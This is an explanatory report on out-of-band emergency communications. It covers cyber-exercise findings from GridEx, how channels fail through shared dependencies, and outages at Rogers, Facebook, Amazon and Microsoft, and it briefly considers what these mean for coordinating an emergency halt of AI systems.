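# Out-of-band emergency communications: what cyber exercises keep finding, and what it means for halting AI

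## Why responders lose the channels they need

Out-of-band emergency communications are the phones, radios, messaging accounts and meeting arrangements that people fall back on when they cannot use or trust their ordinary systems. They matter because an attack on an organisation's computers very often also compromises the systems its staff use to talk to each other, at a time when they need to talk more than usual.

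At four in the morning, ransomware (malicious software that encrypts files so that the attacker can charge for the key) locks the servers of an imaginary freight company. The company's thirty-page response plan might well work, but it is stored on the shared drive, which nobody can now open. The contact list is an appendix to the plan. The link to the emergency meeting is in a calendar that opens only after staff sign in to the company network. The engineer on duty has only her manager's mobile number in her own phone, and her manager is asleep.

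People who write standards already know about part of this problem. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a contingency plan to list the people responsible and their contact details. The organisation must give those people copies, but it must also protect the plan from unauthorised reading and alteration. These duties can conflict. A well-guarded server protects the plan from nearly all threats, but responders lose that copy if they lose the server. A printed copy in an engineer's car survives ransomware, but it goes out of date and can be stolen.

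### In-band and out-of-band channels

An in-band channel runs on the systems that an attacker is hitting or defenders are shutting down. An out-of-band channel keeps working, and people can still trust it, when those systems fail or an attacker controls them. The freight company's email, calendar and shared drive are all in-band. The engineer's own mobile phone is probably out-of-band, though it has only one useful number saved.

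Published definitions differ in strictness. NIST's glossary entry *out of band* covers any information sent through a separate channel, so a second chat application would count even if staff opened it with the same company password. NIST's catalogue, in the passage that CSF Tools' *SC-37* reproduces, is stricter and says the out-of-band channel must not have the same vulnerability or exposure as the in-band one. A loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the in-band channel (messages being read by outsiders, changed by them, or not getting through) should then leave the other channel unaffected. NIST's examples include using the machine in person, using a physically separate network path, and posting a letter. An organisation that sends someone an encrypted file, for instance, should deliver the key by another route.

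The control was written for deliveries of that kind, such as passwords, keys and software updates. MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024) is closer to the emergency use. MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and the defences against them. It defines out-of-band communication as a path that does not depend on the possibly compromised primary network. Its examples are secure messaging apps, encrypted phone lines, satellite links and dedicated emergency systems.

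Whether any of those qualifies as out-of-band depends on the incident. A messaging app on a personal phone is out-of-band when ransomware hits the office, but much less useful when the mobile carrier goes down. The same app may not be out-of-band at all on a phone that the company manages through an account system the attacker now controls. An organisation therefore can't guarantee itself an out-of-band channel just by buying a product marketed as one.

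Network engineers also use "out-of-band" in a narrower sense. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes a separate path for administering routers, firewalls and similar equipment, so that a compromised office computer cannot reach the controls. The most secure design has its own cabling, servers and network devices. A cheaper one sends management traffic over the same physical links as everything else and separates it in software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure* recommends the physically separate kind. A company that reports having "out-of-band access" may mean only a management network, which lets an engineer restart a router during an attack but doesn't let her call the chief executive.

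### Three ways to lose a channel

A response team can lose a channel such as email because it stops working, because it still works but the attacker can read or alter what passes over it, or because the defenders shut it down to contain the attack. These problems need different remedies, but they can look alike to an engineer because in each case she should not use the channel. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them all as outages.

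An outage is the easiest to understand and usually the easiest to notice, because messages bounce or the phone is dead. NIST's explanation of a second control, in CSF Tools' *SC-47*, is that officials respond late to a disruption when they cannot get timely information about it or give timely direction to the people dealing with it. The obvious remedy is another path, and for an outage almost any will do if it does not fail at the same time, such as a second phone line with a different carrier. NIST also suggests naming alternative decision makers in advance and setting limits on what they may do, which requires no equipment. If the freight company had authorized its duty engineer to disconnect the warehouses, it would have mattered less that her manager was asleep.

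Compromise is worse in one respect, because email and meetings seem to work normally while the attacker monitors them. Many companies tie their cloud email and chat to Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. IT Brew's *an action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms* (2023) explains that an attacker with administrator credentials for that directory, which is common in ransomware cases, may be able to look inside both. Drew Schmitt, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told the publication that defenders in that position should assume that most communications on the network are compromised or untrustworthy.

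There is good evidence that attackers use this access to follow the response. *Scattered Spider* (2023, last updated July 2025), an advisory the FBI wrote with six other agencies, describes a criminal group that targets large companies and their IT help desks. Its members often search a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and Exchange Online for conversations about their intrusion. They frequently join the security team's calls about how to remove them, probably to learn how the team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in. Sometimes they create new identities inside the company for this purpose and support them with fake social media profiles.

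A second phone line may not help against such attackers. According to the FBI, the group has persuaded mobile carriers to move a victim's phone number to a SIM card the attackers hold, so that they receive the victim's calls and login codes. Moving the meeting to a new video link doesn't help either if the invitation goes out through the compromised email. The team needs a channel the attackers cannot enter and a way to verify who is on it.

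The distinction appears in MITRE's separate catalogue for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and power grids. Under MITRE's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019), devices and operators need another way to communicate if an attacker blocks communications. If the attacker instead sits between two parties and can alter their messages, operators should use a second channel to check the data arriving on the first. In that case, the primary channel may stay in use throughout, and a low-capacity backup is enough, since reading a few figures aloud over a telephone takes very little bandwidth.

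Defenders can also cut off their own communications. To stop ransomware from spreading, a team may disconnect sites from each other, disable accounts or shut down the mail server, and any of these can silence colleagues who were still working normally. In its catalogue, NIST lists orderly shutdown and alternate information flows among the actions a contingency plan may contain, and tells organisations to consider whether staying in operation conflicts with an ability to disable the system automatically. Unlike the other two losses, a deliberate cut happens when the defenders choose, so they can first open the fallback and confirm that people have joined it. They should not, however, announce the move on a channel that the attacker may be reading. If the shutdown is automatic, they can't choose the timing, so the fallback has to be in place already.

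An AI halt, meaning an ordered emergency stop of some or all AI systems of a given kind, at one company or across many, would be a deliberate cut of this sort. The people carrying it out might be coordinating through email, meeting and scheduling tools that rely on AI. If so, they would lose those tools, or have reason to distrust them, when they gave the order.

### Redundancy and diversity

Most organisations have backups for their communications, but a backup can fail along with the main channel if the two share a dependency. A shared dependency is one component, such as a power supply, a carrier, a cloud region or a sign-in service, whose failure disables several channels at once. The freight company might have counted its email, chat, shared drive and video meetings as four channels, but all of them used the same login.

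Redundancy means having more of the same thing, while diversity means having something that fails for different reasons. Suppose an office has two internet lines, each of which develops a fault in 1 emergency out of 100. If those faults are unrelated and nothing else can go wrong, the office loses both lines in 1 emergency out of 10,000. Now suppose both lines also depend on one power supply, which fails in 2 emergencies out of 100. The office then loses both lines in slightly more than 2 emergencies out of 100, and a third line on the same supply barely changes that figure. Adding a satellite phone with its own battery instead, even one that fails one time in ten, cuts the chance of losing everything to about 2 in 1,000, as long as whatever cuts the power does not also disable the phone.

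This sort of calculation works better for storms and worn-out equipment than for intruders. An attacker who has read the response plan knows what the backup is and can target it, so the failures are no longer independent. According to the FBI, Scattered Spider searches its victims' systems for stored credentials and for instructions on logging in remotely. Diversity still helps against an adversary, but using different accounts, administrators and devices matters more than using different cables.

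The NSA's guidance includes an example from equipment management. An organisation may carefully separate its management traffic from its ordinary traffic but let both networks check passwords against the same authentication server. An attacker who compromises that server can reuse stolen credentials to cross from the ordinary network into the protected one. The NSA says this kind of flaw is often overlooked, which is understandable because the two networks look separate on a cabling diagram.

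Standards call for diverse channels, but unevenly. One NIST control, quoted in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-161 Rev 1*, calls for alternate telecommunications services that are less likely to share a single point of failure with the primary ones. It is part of the moderate and high levels of FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services. The two controls that deal most directly with fallback channels are mostly missing from NIST's baselines, the starting sets of safeguards for systems of a given importance. The one on out-of-band channels is in none of them, and the one on alternate paths for command and control is only in the baseline for high-impact industrial systems. An ordinary company or government office can therefore adopt its whole baseline without either control.

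### How exercises bring this to light

A shared dependency is hard to see while everything works. NIST advises that disrupting a system is often the best way to assess its resilience, and that simulated attacks can reveal unexpected dependencies. Few organisations want to switch off their own email on a working day, so much of the evidence comes from less disruptive exercises.

The gentlest kind of exercise is the tabletop, a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do in a scenario, without operating real systems. JAMK's *What is a cyber exercise*, a Finnish university's course page, explains that a facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions, and the participants talk through their roles, decisions and coordination. Tabletop exercises are cheap and good at exposing disagreement over who is in charge. They are less good at testing communication channels, because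 a manager who answers "we would ring everyone on the emergency list" has not had to find the list. In a functional exercise, by contrast, people perform their duties as they would in an emergency.

Three large exercise series recur in this field. GridEx is the largest security exercise for North America's electricity industry, and the information-sharing centre of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) runs it every two years. More than 370 organisations joined the eighth edition in November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise* (2025). Cyber Storm is a US government series, mandated by Congress, that began in February 2006 with over 115 organisations, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm*. Locked Shields is a cyber defence exercise run by NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. The Japanese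 technology company NEC helped design and build the environment for the 2026 edition (NEC, 2026).

In Security Magazine's *GridEx*, Kate Ledesma, a manager at NERC's information-sharing centre, says GridEx began as a tabletop exercise and grew. Its main part is now distributed play, in which each organisation runs its own version of a common scenario at its own site. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, described participants in the 2025 edition working from their usual workplaces over two days while a control cell in the Washington area managed the play and gathered lessons. One stated objective was to find where the industry could strengthen its PACE arrangements, which are ranked lists of primary, alternate, contingency and emergency channels.

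The control cell drives the exercise with injects, which are scripted events or messages given to players. According to the Cyber Policy Portal glossary, injects can be written, spoken or even televised. An inject might tell a utility that its email has failed, and the players then have to respond as if it had. These failures are usually simulated while the real systems keep running, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Ledesma reports that simulated communication failures prompted players to turn to backup tools. This is evidence that the players had backups, but it doesn't show whether those backups would have survived a real attack.

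After an exercise, the participants usually hold a debrief, and the organiser then writes an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. The 2025 GridEx had its distributed play on 18 and 19 November and a tabletop on the 20th (American Public Power Association [APPA], 2025). NERC released its report, with recommendations from both parts, on 2 March 2026 (APPA, 2026). Such reports are most of what outsiders can see of an exercise. Participants contribute to them but may not want to reveal their own weaknesses, so a problem that keeps appearing in them deserves to be taken seriously.

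## What the exercises found, 2006 to 2026

In November 2013, more than 2,000 people from 234 organisations spent a day and a half responding to a simulated attack on the North American power grid in the second GridEx exercise. The scenario combined physical attacks on power plants and transmission equipment with a cyberattack modelled on Shamoon, a virus that can stop a computer from starting up. The players' email and telephones kept working throughout, and the organisers used email to tell them about the simulated events.

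According to NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx II After-Action Report* (2014), participants acknowledged that in a real attack, events this severe could degrade or disable their email and phones. They also identified vulnerable communications channels that had no redundancy. Some participants acted as if their usual channels had been affected. System operators, for example, switched to voice lines that did not depend on voice over internet protocol, which carries phone calls over a computer network. NERC advised utilities to review their communications infrastructure, identify redundancies or alternatives, and consider out-of-band channels for talking to their own staff and to outsiders.

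Communications came up again in the three most recent editions. According to NERC's report on the 2021 exercise, executives from 88 organisations agreed that a loss of communications "would essentially halt the grid restoration process". In 2023 the operators' voice backups could not make up for everything the scenario disabled, and Daily Energy Insider reported that the recommendations that followed included options for maintaining voice and data communications. After the 2025 exercise, NERC made a recommendation, reproduced in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*, about the links between the reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across whole regions, and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which industry executives deal with the government. The two groups would have to work together in a large emergency.

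| Exercise | What the scenario took away | What players found or lacked | What was supposed to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridEx II, 2013 | Nothing in practice, though some players acted as if email and internet phones were down | Vulnerable channels had no redundancy, and industry conference calls ran short of capacity | Utilities: review infrastructure, identify alternatives, consider out-of-band channels. NERC: expand conference calling |
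| GridEx VI, 2021 | Communications, in the executives' discussion | Executives agreed that the loss would essentially halt restoration of the grid | Government and companies: work out who should provide which support |
| GridEx VII, 2023 | More voice communication than operators' backups could replace | The reliability coordinators' hotline had no diverse path, and executives with satellite phones had no common directory | Industry and government: look at options for maintaining voice and data communications |
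| GridEx VIII, 2025 | Communications, among other things | Coordination between reliability coordinators and the industry council needed strengthening | Both groups: improve their communication processes |

All four rows concern one industry on one continent. They can't show whether hospitals or banks have the same weaknesses, or whether Cyber Storm, which began five years before GridEx, produced similar findings.

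### How often the finding recurs

GridEx has had eight editions since 2011. All four in the table support the broad finding that communications would be a serious problem in a major attack, but only 2013 and 2023 clearly show that an important channel has no independent alternative. The 2021 executives described how bad the loss would be, which doesn't show whether they had a backup. The 2025 recommendation is about processes, which can be poor even when organisations have excellent telephones.

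The 2021 statement in particular makes the situation sound worse than it was. Brandon Wales, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told Utility Dive that the report was "not implying that there are no backups". Utilities already used satellite phones, mobile radios and other methods when landlines and mobile networks were down. Wales was worried that the power and telephone industries depend on each other. Telephone companies can't operate effectively without power, and power companies need communications to restore it because the work has to be carefully sequenced.

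The record has an eight-year gap between the 2013 and 2021 exercises. RTO Insider's *GridEx III Shows Vulnerability of Power Grid to Cyberattack* says the 2015 drill highlighted several vulnerabilities, which is too general to establish whether communications was one of them. The 2017 and 2019 exercises are also not counted as evidence either way. The finding may have come up every time in those years, or it may have disappeared and returned.

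In the first edition, in 2011, NERC's information-sharing centre used fairly scripted teleconferences. In 2013 it could call the industry together whenever conditions required, and the conference system ran short of capacity. The same weakness might have existed in 2011, but a scripted call with a tenth of the players reporting in was unlikely to reveal it.

Several related problems recur across the exercises, and fixing one may not fix the others.

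### What was missing each time

During the 2013 exercise, the information-sharing centre and NERC's grid-monitoring staff hosted four industry-wide calls, giving participants assessments of the damage, the state of the grid and possible countermeasures. Participants found the calls effective overall, but technical problems and a shortage of capacity limited how many could take part, and NERC recommended expanding the system. A backup conference line of the same size would also have been too small for everyone who wanted to join.

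Staff ran short of capacity too. In 2013, 64 percent of the organisations playing in full reported to the information-sharing centre, up from 10 percent in 2011. The US Department of Energy received 67 of its standard emergency reports, up from fewer than 10. NERC rightly counted this as progress, but some participants pointed out that reporting took up key staff. They were also receiving advisories from several agencies at once, and NERC recommended filtering and consolidating these so that utilities could process them quickly. An organisation that installed extra channels could still have too few people to read them.

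A missing diverse path is a different fault, and the 2023 finding about the hotline is the most troubling in the table. Reliability coordinators each watch over their own region, and they need the hotline to talk urgently during an attack that crosses regional boundaries. Without a diverse path, a single failure in whatever carries the hotline could cut the coordinators off from one another, however many handsets each has. In 2013 NERC described channels without redundancy at utilities and addressed its advice to utilities. The 2023 weakness was in a channel that the coordinators share, so it does not show that the same people ignored the same advice, but it is at a more important point in the system.

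Some of the 2013 players also ran into shared dependencies unrelated to telephones. They reported that the cyberattack degraded their security cameras and other surveillance equipment while the scenario also had physical attackers in the field. Others isolated parts of their networks to contain the malware and had trouble balancing this against keeping the business running. Some said they needed a more formal review of which systems depended on which.

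In 2023, executives had satellite phones, which can work when the local telephone network doesn't, but they had no common list of each other's numbers. They could have had trouble reaching each other even if every phone worked.

NERC had observed something similar ten years earlier, in 2013. Companies shared information according to their policies, but the sharing was also "highly relationship-driven", with people calling those they knew. This is quick, and it partly solves the identity problem because a familiar voice gives some reassurance, but it works only for people who have those relationships and only until they change jobs. NERC advised organisations to write formal communication paths and points of contact into their procedures.

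Players with a working phone and the right number may still not know whom they are supposed to call or about what. In 2013 the information-sharing centre set up two "Hydra" teams, groups of affected organisations that worked with its specialists. Some participants did not know what these teams did, and much of the grid-operating community did not know what guidance to expect from them, when to expect it or how it would arrive. Many utilities were also unsure when an incident was serious enough to report and what format to use. The 2025 recommendation about the reliability coordinators and the industry council seems to address the same problem, though "communication processes" could also cover contact lists or equipment.

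Finally, players may not want to rely on the tool they have. In 2013, about 70 percent of organisations rated their dealings with the information-sharing centre as effective or very effective, but only about half said the same of its tools, such as its secure web portal. NERC pointed out in the tools' defence that they had not existed in 2011. Some utilities did not know how to enrol in the portal or set it up to receive the alerts they needed, which would be hard to sort out during a crisis.

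This is doubt about whether a tool is any use. Nothing in the table addresses the separate fear that an attacker is reading the messages. In 2013 NERC wrote of channels that could be "degraded or not functional", in a scenario where intruders had penetrated company networks and were sending deceptive emails to selected staff. Those players had at least as much reason to wonder who else could see their email as whether it would stop working. The FBI has described attackers joining their victims' incident calls, so the exercise findings probably understate the risk of eavesdropping.

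### What an exercise can prove

Communications failed in the November 2025 exercise because planners had written the failure into the scenario by June. That month, Ed Figuli, who trains operators at the grid operator PJM, presented the scenario. His *GridEx VIII Update* (Figuli, 2025) includes malware, physical attacks on substations, wildfires, a heatwave, the loss of a software tool called eDart and "Communications Disrupted" in its outline.

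Their failure in an exercise therefore isn't evidence of how likely they are to fail in a real attack. A planner can write the loss of every telephone in North America into a scenario with one sentence. The players' response is better evidence. If the scenario removes the hotline and nobody can name another way to reach the other coordinators, there probably isn't one, or at least the people who would need it don't know about it. The effect in an emergency would be much the same.

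An exercise reveals less when players can name a backup than when they cannot, because the backup may not work. Players who do switch to a backup may also have been prompted. In 2013 the organisers wrote down in advance how they expected players to respond to each inject, and in some cases sent extra injects when the expected response did not come. This keeps an exercise on track, but makes a successful switch weaker evidence that players would have made it unaided.

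Compressing time also distorts the results. The 2013 planners fit about four hours of the scenario into each hour of play. A real telephone call can't be sped up to match, so a slow fallback, such as reading a list of instructions to twenty sites over one line, would have looked slower than it was. The compression would also have hidden some weaknesses. For example, a battery that runs flat after eight hours would have lasted through a scenario day that took three or four hours to play.

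GridEx also varied from one participant to another. Organisations that played in full could rewrite the injects to suit their local conditions and objectives, though the organisers asked them to stay consistent with the common scenario. Others followed the scenario and discussed internally what it would mean for them. A utility that was worried about its radios could have concentrated on them, or avoided testing them if it preferred not to find out whether they worked. This flexibility makes the exercise more useful to the participants, but it makes the combined result much harder to interpret and comparisons between years even less reliable.

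The after-action survey introduces further selection. In 2013 the lead planners filled it in, so the people who had prepared the exercise at each organisation also judged it. Over 98 percent said it had been useful for finding ways to improve their plans for cyber incidents. They may well have been right, but their answers aren't an independent assessment.

By 2023 the response rate was also a problem, since only 82 of the 252 organisations returned the survey. Suppose, for illustration, that 41 of those 82 had reported a gap in their backup communications. The true share among all 252 could then be anywhere from 16 percent, if none of the 170 others had the gap, to 84 percent, if all of them did. The organisations that didn't reply may have been less engaged and therefore worse prepared, or they may have had nothing to complain about, and the survey gives no way to tell which.

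NERC also removes names and identifying details from its findings, and in 2013 it promised not to use information from players to enforce its standards. This probably makes players more candid, but outsiders cannot check whether a company that lacked a backup in one exercise had one by the next.

The executives' discussions record considered opinion and don't test whether the grid can recover. The 2013 tabletop had 31 direct participants, 14 of them industry executives and 17 senior officials. In 2021, executives from 88 organisations agreed that losing communications would essentially halt the recovery. Because they would be in charge of that recovery, their opinion deserves weight on how much restoration depends on communications, but less on whether a given radio works.

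The conference calls of 2013 may be the strongest single observation in the table, because every other entry involves some simulation. Planners had not scripted a problem with the calls. People tried to join them on the system they would have used in a real emergency, and it did not have enough capacity.

### Why it keeps coming back

Cost is the most obvious explanation, and it plausibly accounts for the lack of a diverse path on a hotline. A second communications network is hard to justify in a budget because nobody uses it in a good year. But cost doesn't explain the lack of a directory, which a competent assistant could compile in a week.

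No single company owns the directory or the hotline. A utility can buy itself a radio system, but it can't decide alone what list every other executive will carry or how a channel between a dozen or more coordinators will be routed. Wales made a similar point about the division between government and industry after the 2021 exercise, telling Utility Dive that there were questions about what support the government could provide and what companies should be ready to handle themselves. Wales expected to work on those questions over the two years before the next GridEx.

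Jesse Sythe, who has managed the GridEx programme since joining the information-sharing centre in 2022, is responsible for following up on action items and recommendations, according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026). But that responsibility doesn't in itself bring the budget or authority to carry out a recommendation. Most of the report's advice is for other organisations to act on, and Sythe's role doesn't establish whether they did.

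Staff turnover is a plausible explanation with less direct support. People who learned in 2013 that their phones had no backup may have retired by 2023 and taken that knowledge with them. Sythe is a counterexample, who coordinated five editions at the utility Eversource's control centre in Connecticut before taking over the whole programme. But one long career doesn't show much about an industry, and this one may be unusual.

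There is better evidence of turnover among organisations. About 75 took part in 2011 and 234 in 2013, so at least two thirds of the 2013 group had not played before. Participation rose by 48 percent between 2023 and 2025, to more than 370 organisations, and the American Public Power Association reports a 70 percent increase among small and medium-sized utilities. Even if every organisation from 2023 came back, roughly a third of the 2025 group had not taken part that year. When a small utility first discovers that its email and phones share a network, the finding recurs, even if every utility that discovered this in 2013 has since fixed it. Turnover could explain much of what players report from their own sites. It can't explain the hotline finding, because the reliability coordinators are a small group and 14 coordinators and system operators were already playing in 2013.

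The planners also make the scenarios harder. In 2013 they deliberately escalated the executives' tabletop until it clearly exceeded the industry's normal ability to respond, to force a discussion of policy. But they ruled an in-depth discussion of the grid's dependence on other industries out of scope. By 2021 the grid's dependence on telecommunications was one of the executives' main topics, and in 2023 the planners took away more than the voice backups could replace. Telecommunications companies took part in 2025.

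If planners always set scenarios just beyond what players can handle, players will always fall short, and an industry that improved steadily for twelve years would produce much the same reports as one that did not improve at all. The only way to tell the difference would be to rerun an old scenario and see whether players now cope. This explanation fits the overwhelmed voice backups of 2023 well, because the shortfall depends on how severe the planners made the scenario. It fits the hotline less well, because whether a channel has a diverse path doesn't depend on the scenario, and a harder one can only make the absence more obvious.

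Communications problems also compete for attention with the other findings in the reports. When NERC published its findings from the 2025 exercise, Utility Dive's article focused on drones, which utilities may not legally bring down in most circumstances. The headline summary of RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentioned a sporting event, drones and military threats. Press coverage is at best a rough guide to what utilities spend money on. Still, a manager with one budget and a long list of recommendations is likely to begin with the threat that has been in the news, rather than a problem newspapers are unlikely to cover, such as a missing phone list.

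Of these explanations, unclear ownership seems to fit the problems with shared channels best, and the arrival of new participants fits the gaps at individual utilities. Cost probably makes both worse. Harder scenarios would produce some repeat findings in any case, which is a reason for caution about the whole record. The missing directory is the most telling case, because a directory needs no new technology and very little money, and it would have been useful in a much milder scenario than the one that revealed the gap.

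## Tracing what each channel depends on

The simplest version of the dependency review that some GridEx players wanted in 2013 needs a spreadsheet and some patience with suppliers. Someone lists every channel that the response plan names, including any it mentions only in passing, such as an instruction to convene a conference call. For each channel, they write down nine things:

- **Power:** what supplies the handset, the switchboard and the mast, how long any batteries last, and who can switch them off.
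- **Local access:** the wifi, cabling or mast that connects the user, and any locked door between the user and the equipment.
- **Carrier:** the company that sells the connection, and the company whose network it resells, if that is a different one.
- **Core network:** the central routers that carry the traffic. Two products from one carrier often share them.
- **Cloud host:** the company and region whose computers run the service.
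- **Sign-in service:** whatever checks the password and any login code, and the route by which the code arrives.
- **Directory:** where people look up the number, the address or the meeting link.
- **Device management:** the system through which the organisation can lock, wipe or update the device.
- **Operators:** the people who keep the channel running, and how anyone would reach them.

They then mark every item that appears more than once. Finally, for each attack they are worried about, they ask which items it would remove and which ones the defenders would remove themselves to contain it.

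Here is the result for the imaginary freight company, whose plan names four channels.

| | Email | Video meetings | Desk phones | Company mobiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Office supply | Office supply | Office supply | Own battery, carrier's masts |
| Local access | Office network | Office network | Office network | Carrier A's masts |
| Carrier | A | A | A | A |
| Core network | Carrier A's | Carrier A's | Carrier A's | Carrier A's |
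| Cloud host | Supplier M | Supplier M | Supplier P, which rents from M | None for plain calls |
| Sign-in service | Company login | Company login | Company login | Passcode on the phone |
| Directory | Company address book | Links in email and calendar | Company address book | Company address book |
| Device management | Company system | Company system | Supplier P | Company system |
| Operators | IT team | IT team | IT team and P | IT team and A |

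Carrier A keeps working during the ransomware attack at four in the morning, so the one dependency listed for all four channels in the table is not what fails. The attack takes down the company login, and with it the email, the meetings, the desk phones and the address book. The mobiles still make calls, but nobody has the numbers. The desk phones also need the office network, so they can't work if the defenders then disconnect it. If the defenders think the attacker controls the device management system, they may have to stop trusting the mobiles as well.

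Counting the repeats is only a start, because an item that appears twice may matter much more in a given attack than one that appears four times. The company should repeat the last step for each kind of incident, since the answer for ransomware is of little use for a carrier outage.

A company could trace dependencies indefinitely, since every supplier has suppliers of its own. It can reasonably stop when it finds that two channels share something that could plausibly fail. It then knows that it can't count them as two independent channels, and finding another shared dependency would not change that.

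### When a carrier depends on itself

Rogers Communications, which sells mobile, home phone and internet service across Canada, had a table much like the freight company's. On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million of its customers lost service for about a day. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, attributes the outage to a filter that staff deleted from some routers during an upgrade. Without the filter, those routers sent more routing information than the core network could process, which crashed it within minutes.

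The mobile and fixed-line networks shared that core. Xona did not consider this a design flaw, because many carriers make the same choice to balance cost against performance. But Rogers's management network, which engineers use to reach and fix equipment, also ran over the core, and the operations centre had no backup link from another company. Engineers could not log in to the failed routers remotely, so Rogers had to send people to them.

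Most of those people also used Rogers for their own phones and internet. The company correctly put the incident in its most serious category, which called for a fully staffed emergency centre, but had trouble assembling the staff because it could not easily call them. Close to five hours after the failure began, it sent SIM cards from other carriers to its remote sites. Finding the cause took about 14 hours. The loss of phones does not explain all of that delay. The engineers also lacked the error logs from the failed routers and had made several changes the same night, which led them to suspect the wrong one first.

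Rogers's chief technology officer contacted his counterparts at two rival carriers, Bell and Telus, at 6:00, a little over an hour after the failure. The companies that run Canada's 9-1-1 emergency call networks heard nothing until 8:39. Rogers explained that its operations centre had no connection before then. Xona pointed out that Rogers could have designated someone outside the centre to send the warning. The operators row of a trace should therefore include the person who sends each urgent message and that person's carrier.

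Rogers' radio masts stayed on while the core network behind them was down, so many customers' phones did not automatically switch to another network for emergency calls. They might have switched if the masts had failed too. A trace that covers only the complete failure of each item would miss this.

Rogers had a business continuity programme when this happened, and it trained the team running the programme every year. It has since built a separate management network and given everyone on its incident and crisis teams a backup connection from another provider.

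### The tools for the repair

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Facebook had a separate path to its equipment, but lost that in the same outage. Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, wrote in the company's engineering account that a command issued during routine maintenance had disconnected its data centres. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

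Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, could no longer reach the data centres. As designed, they then withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to reach them. Communications of the ACM quotes Janardhan's explanation that the servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational". Checking only whether the servers were running would not have revealed the problem.

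The loss of the name servers also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. The ISP Column (2021) quotes an anonymous employee who told NBC News that there was no internal tooling and that staff couldn't even reach tools from other companies. The employee did not explain why, but staff may have signed in to those outside tools through Facebook's systems, or their computers may have needed Facebook's network to reach anything.

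According to Janardhan, the out-of-band network was also down, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. They needed extra time because security measures against intruders made it hard to get in and work on the machines. This was out-of-band access in the narrower sense that network engineers use, and it evidently shared something with the network it was supposed to restore. Accepting the label "out-of-band" in a trace without filling in the nine rows underneath it would be a mistake.

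The repair tools need their own columns, alongside email and telephones. Otherwise an organisation may be able to discuss the failure but not fix it. Organisations that had nothing else to do with Facebook's network also lost a channel that day if their fallback was a WhatsApp group.

### Suppliers behind the supplier

Signal, an encrypted messaging app, is a popular fallback, and in most of the nine rows it shares nothing with an ordinary company's email. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia interrupted Signal, as its president, Meredith Whittaker, confirmed. Amazon traced the fault to the automated system that manages network addresses for one of its database services.

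An organisation that ran its own systems in that region and kept Signal for emergencies could have lost both at once. Signal's encryption wouldn't have helped, because it stops others from reading messages but doesn't ensure that they arrive. If the organisation's main systems run somewhere else, Signal's dependence on Amazon may be acceptable, but the organisation should document it.

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 disabled more of the channels in the table at once. Exchange Online, its hosted email service, was impaired from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. Most users could not open their mailboxes in Outlook by any of the usual routes, including the web and mobile versions. Webmail was not an independent backup for the desktop program, because both depended on Exchange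 Online.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists 14 affected services. They include Teams, the chat and meeting product many companies would turn to when email fails. They also include Defender, a security product, and Intune, which manages phones and laptops. A security team that had bought everything from Microsoft might have had trouble with email, meetings, alerts and control over staff devices on the same afternoon.

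The cause was a defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to and from Exchange Online. It surfaced when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had shifted onto the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the service could normally have handled all three together. The executive Charles Lamanna explained that the defect overloaded servers until they stopped responding (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*). The service then redistributed traffic automatically, and the failure cascaded.

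No customer could have found this by tracing dependencies. Even if Microsoft had given customers an accurate diagram of its gateways some months earlier, the diagram might have been wrong by November, because the Teams traffic had moved. When an organisation can't see inside a supplier, it is safest to assume that all of that supplier's products fail together. That assumption will be wrong on most days, but the only consequence is that the organisation keeps one extra channel from another supplier.

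The severity also varied by place and time. Redmond (2026) wrote in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that email began arriving again at around 10:00 GMT on the 13th, six hours before the outage officially ended. During those hours, one member of a response team could have had a working mailbox while another had none, and the first might well have kept sending instructions that the second never saw.

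The organisations that coped used fairly ordinary means. Japan's government arranged alternatives such as telephones, according to ABC News' *Microsoft struggles to restore services as outage hits companies and governments worldwide* (2026), and Air India temporarily rerouted its email. British police forces could not receive crime reports online and asked people to ring instead, according to Chan's *Microsoft struggles to restore email and other services in a global outage* (2026). Telephones helped because they did not run through the failed gateways, but a company that makes its desk calls through Teams could not have assumed that its calls would avoid them too.

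### Everyone signing in at once

Five days after the Microsoft outage began, the NSA had trouble with NSANet, its classified internal network. The NSA said scheduled routine maintenance had caused "temporary degradation" affecting some internal systems, but that mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational.

Accounts differ on how bad the disruption was. In ABC News' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026), a defence official described the network as down. Matishak (2026), in *NSA Net, agency’s classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, cited one person who said the service was intermittent and another who said it had been unstable for weeks. If that last account is right, the maintenance may have triggered the disruption in a system that was already unstable.

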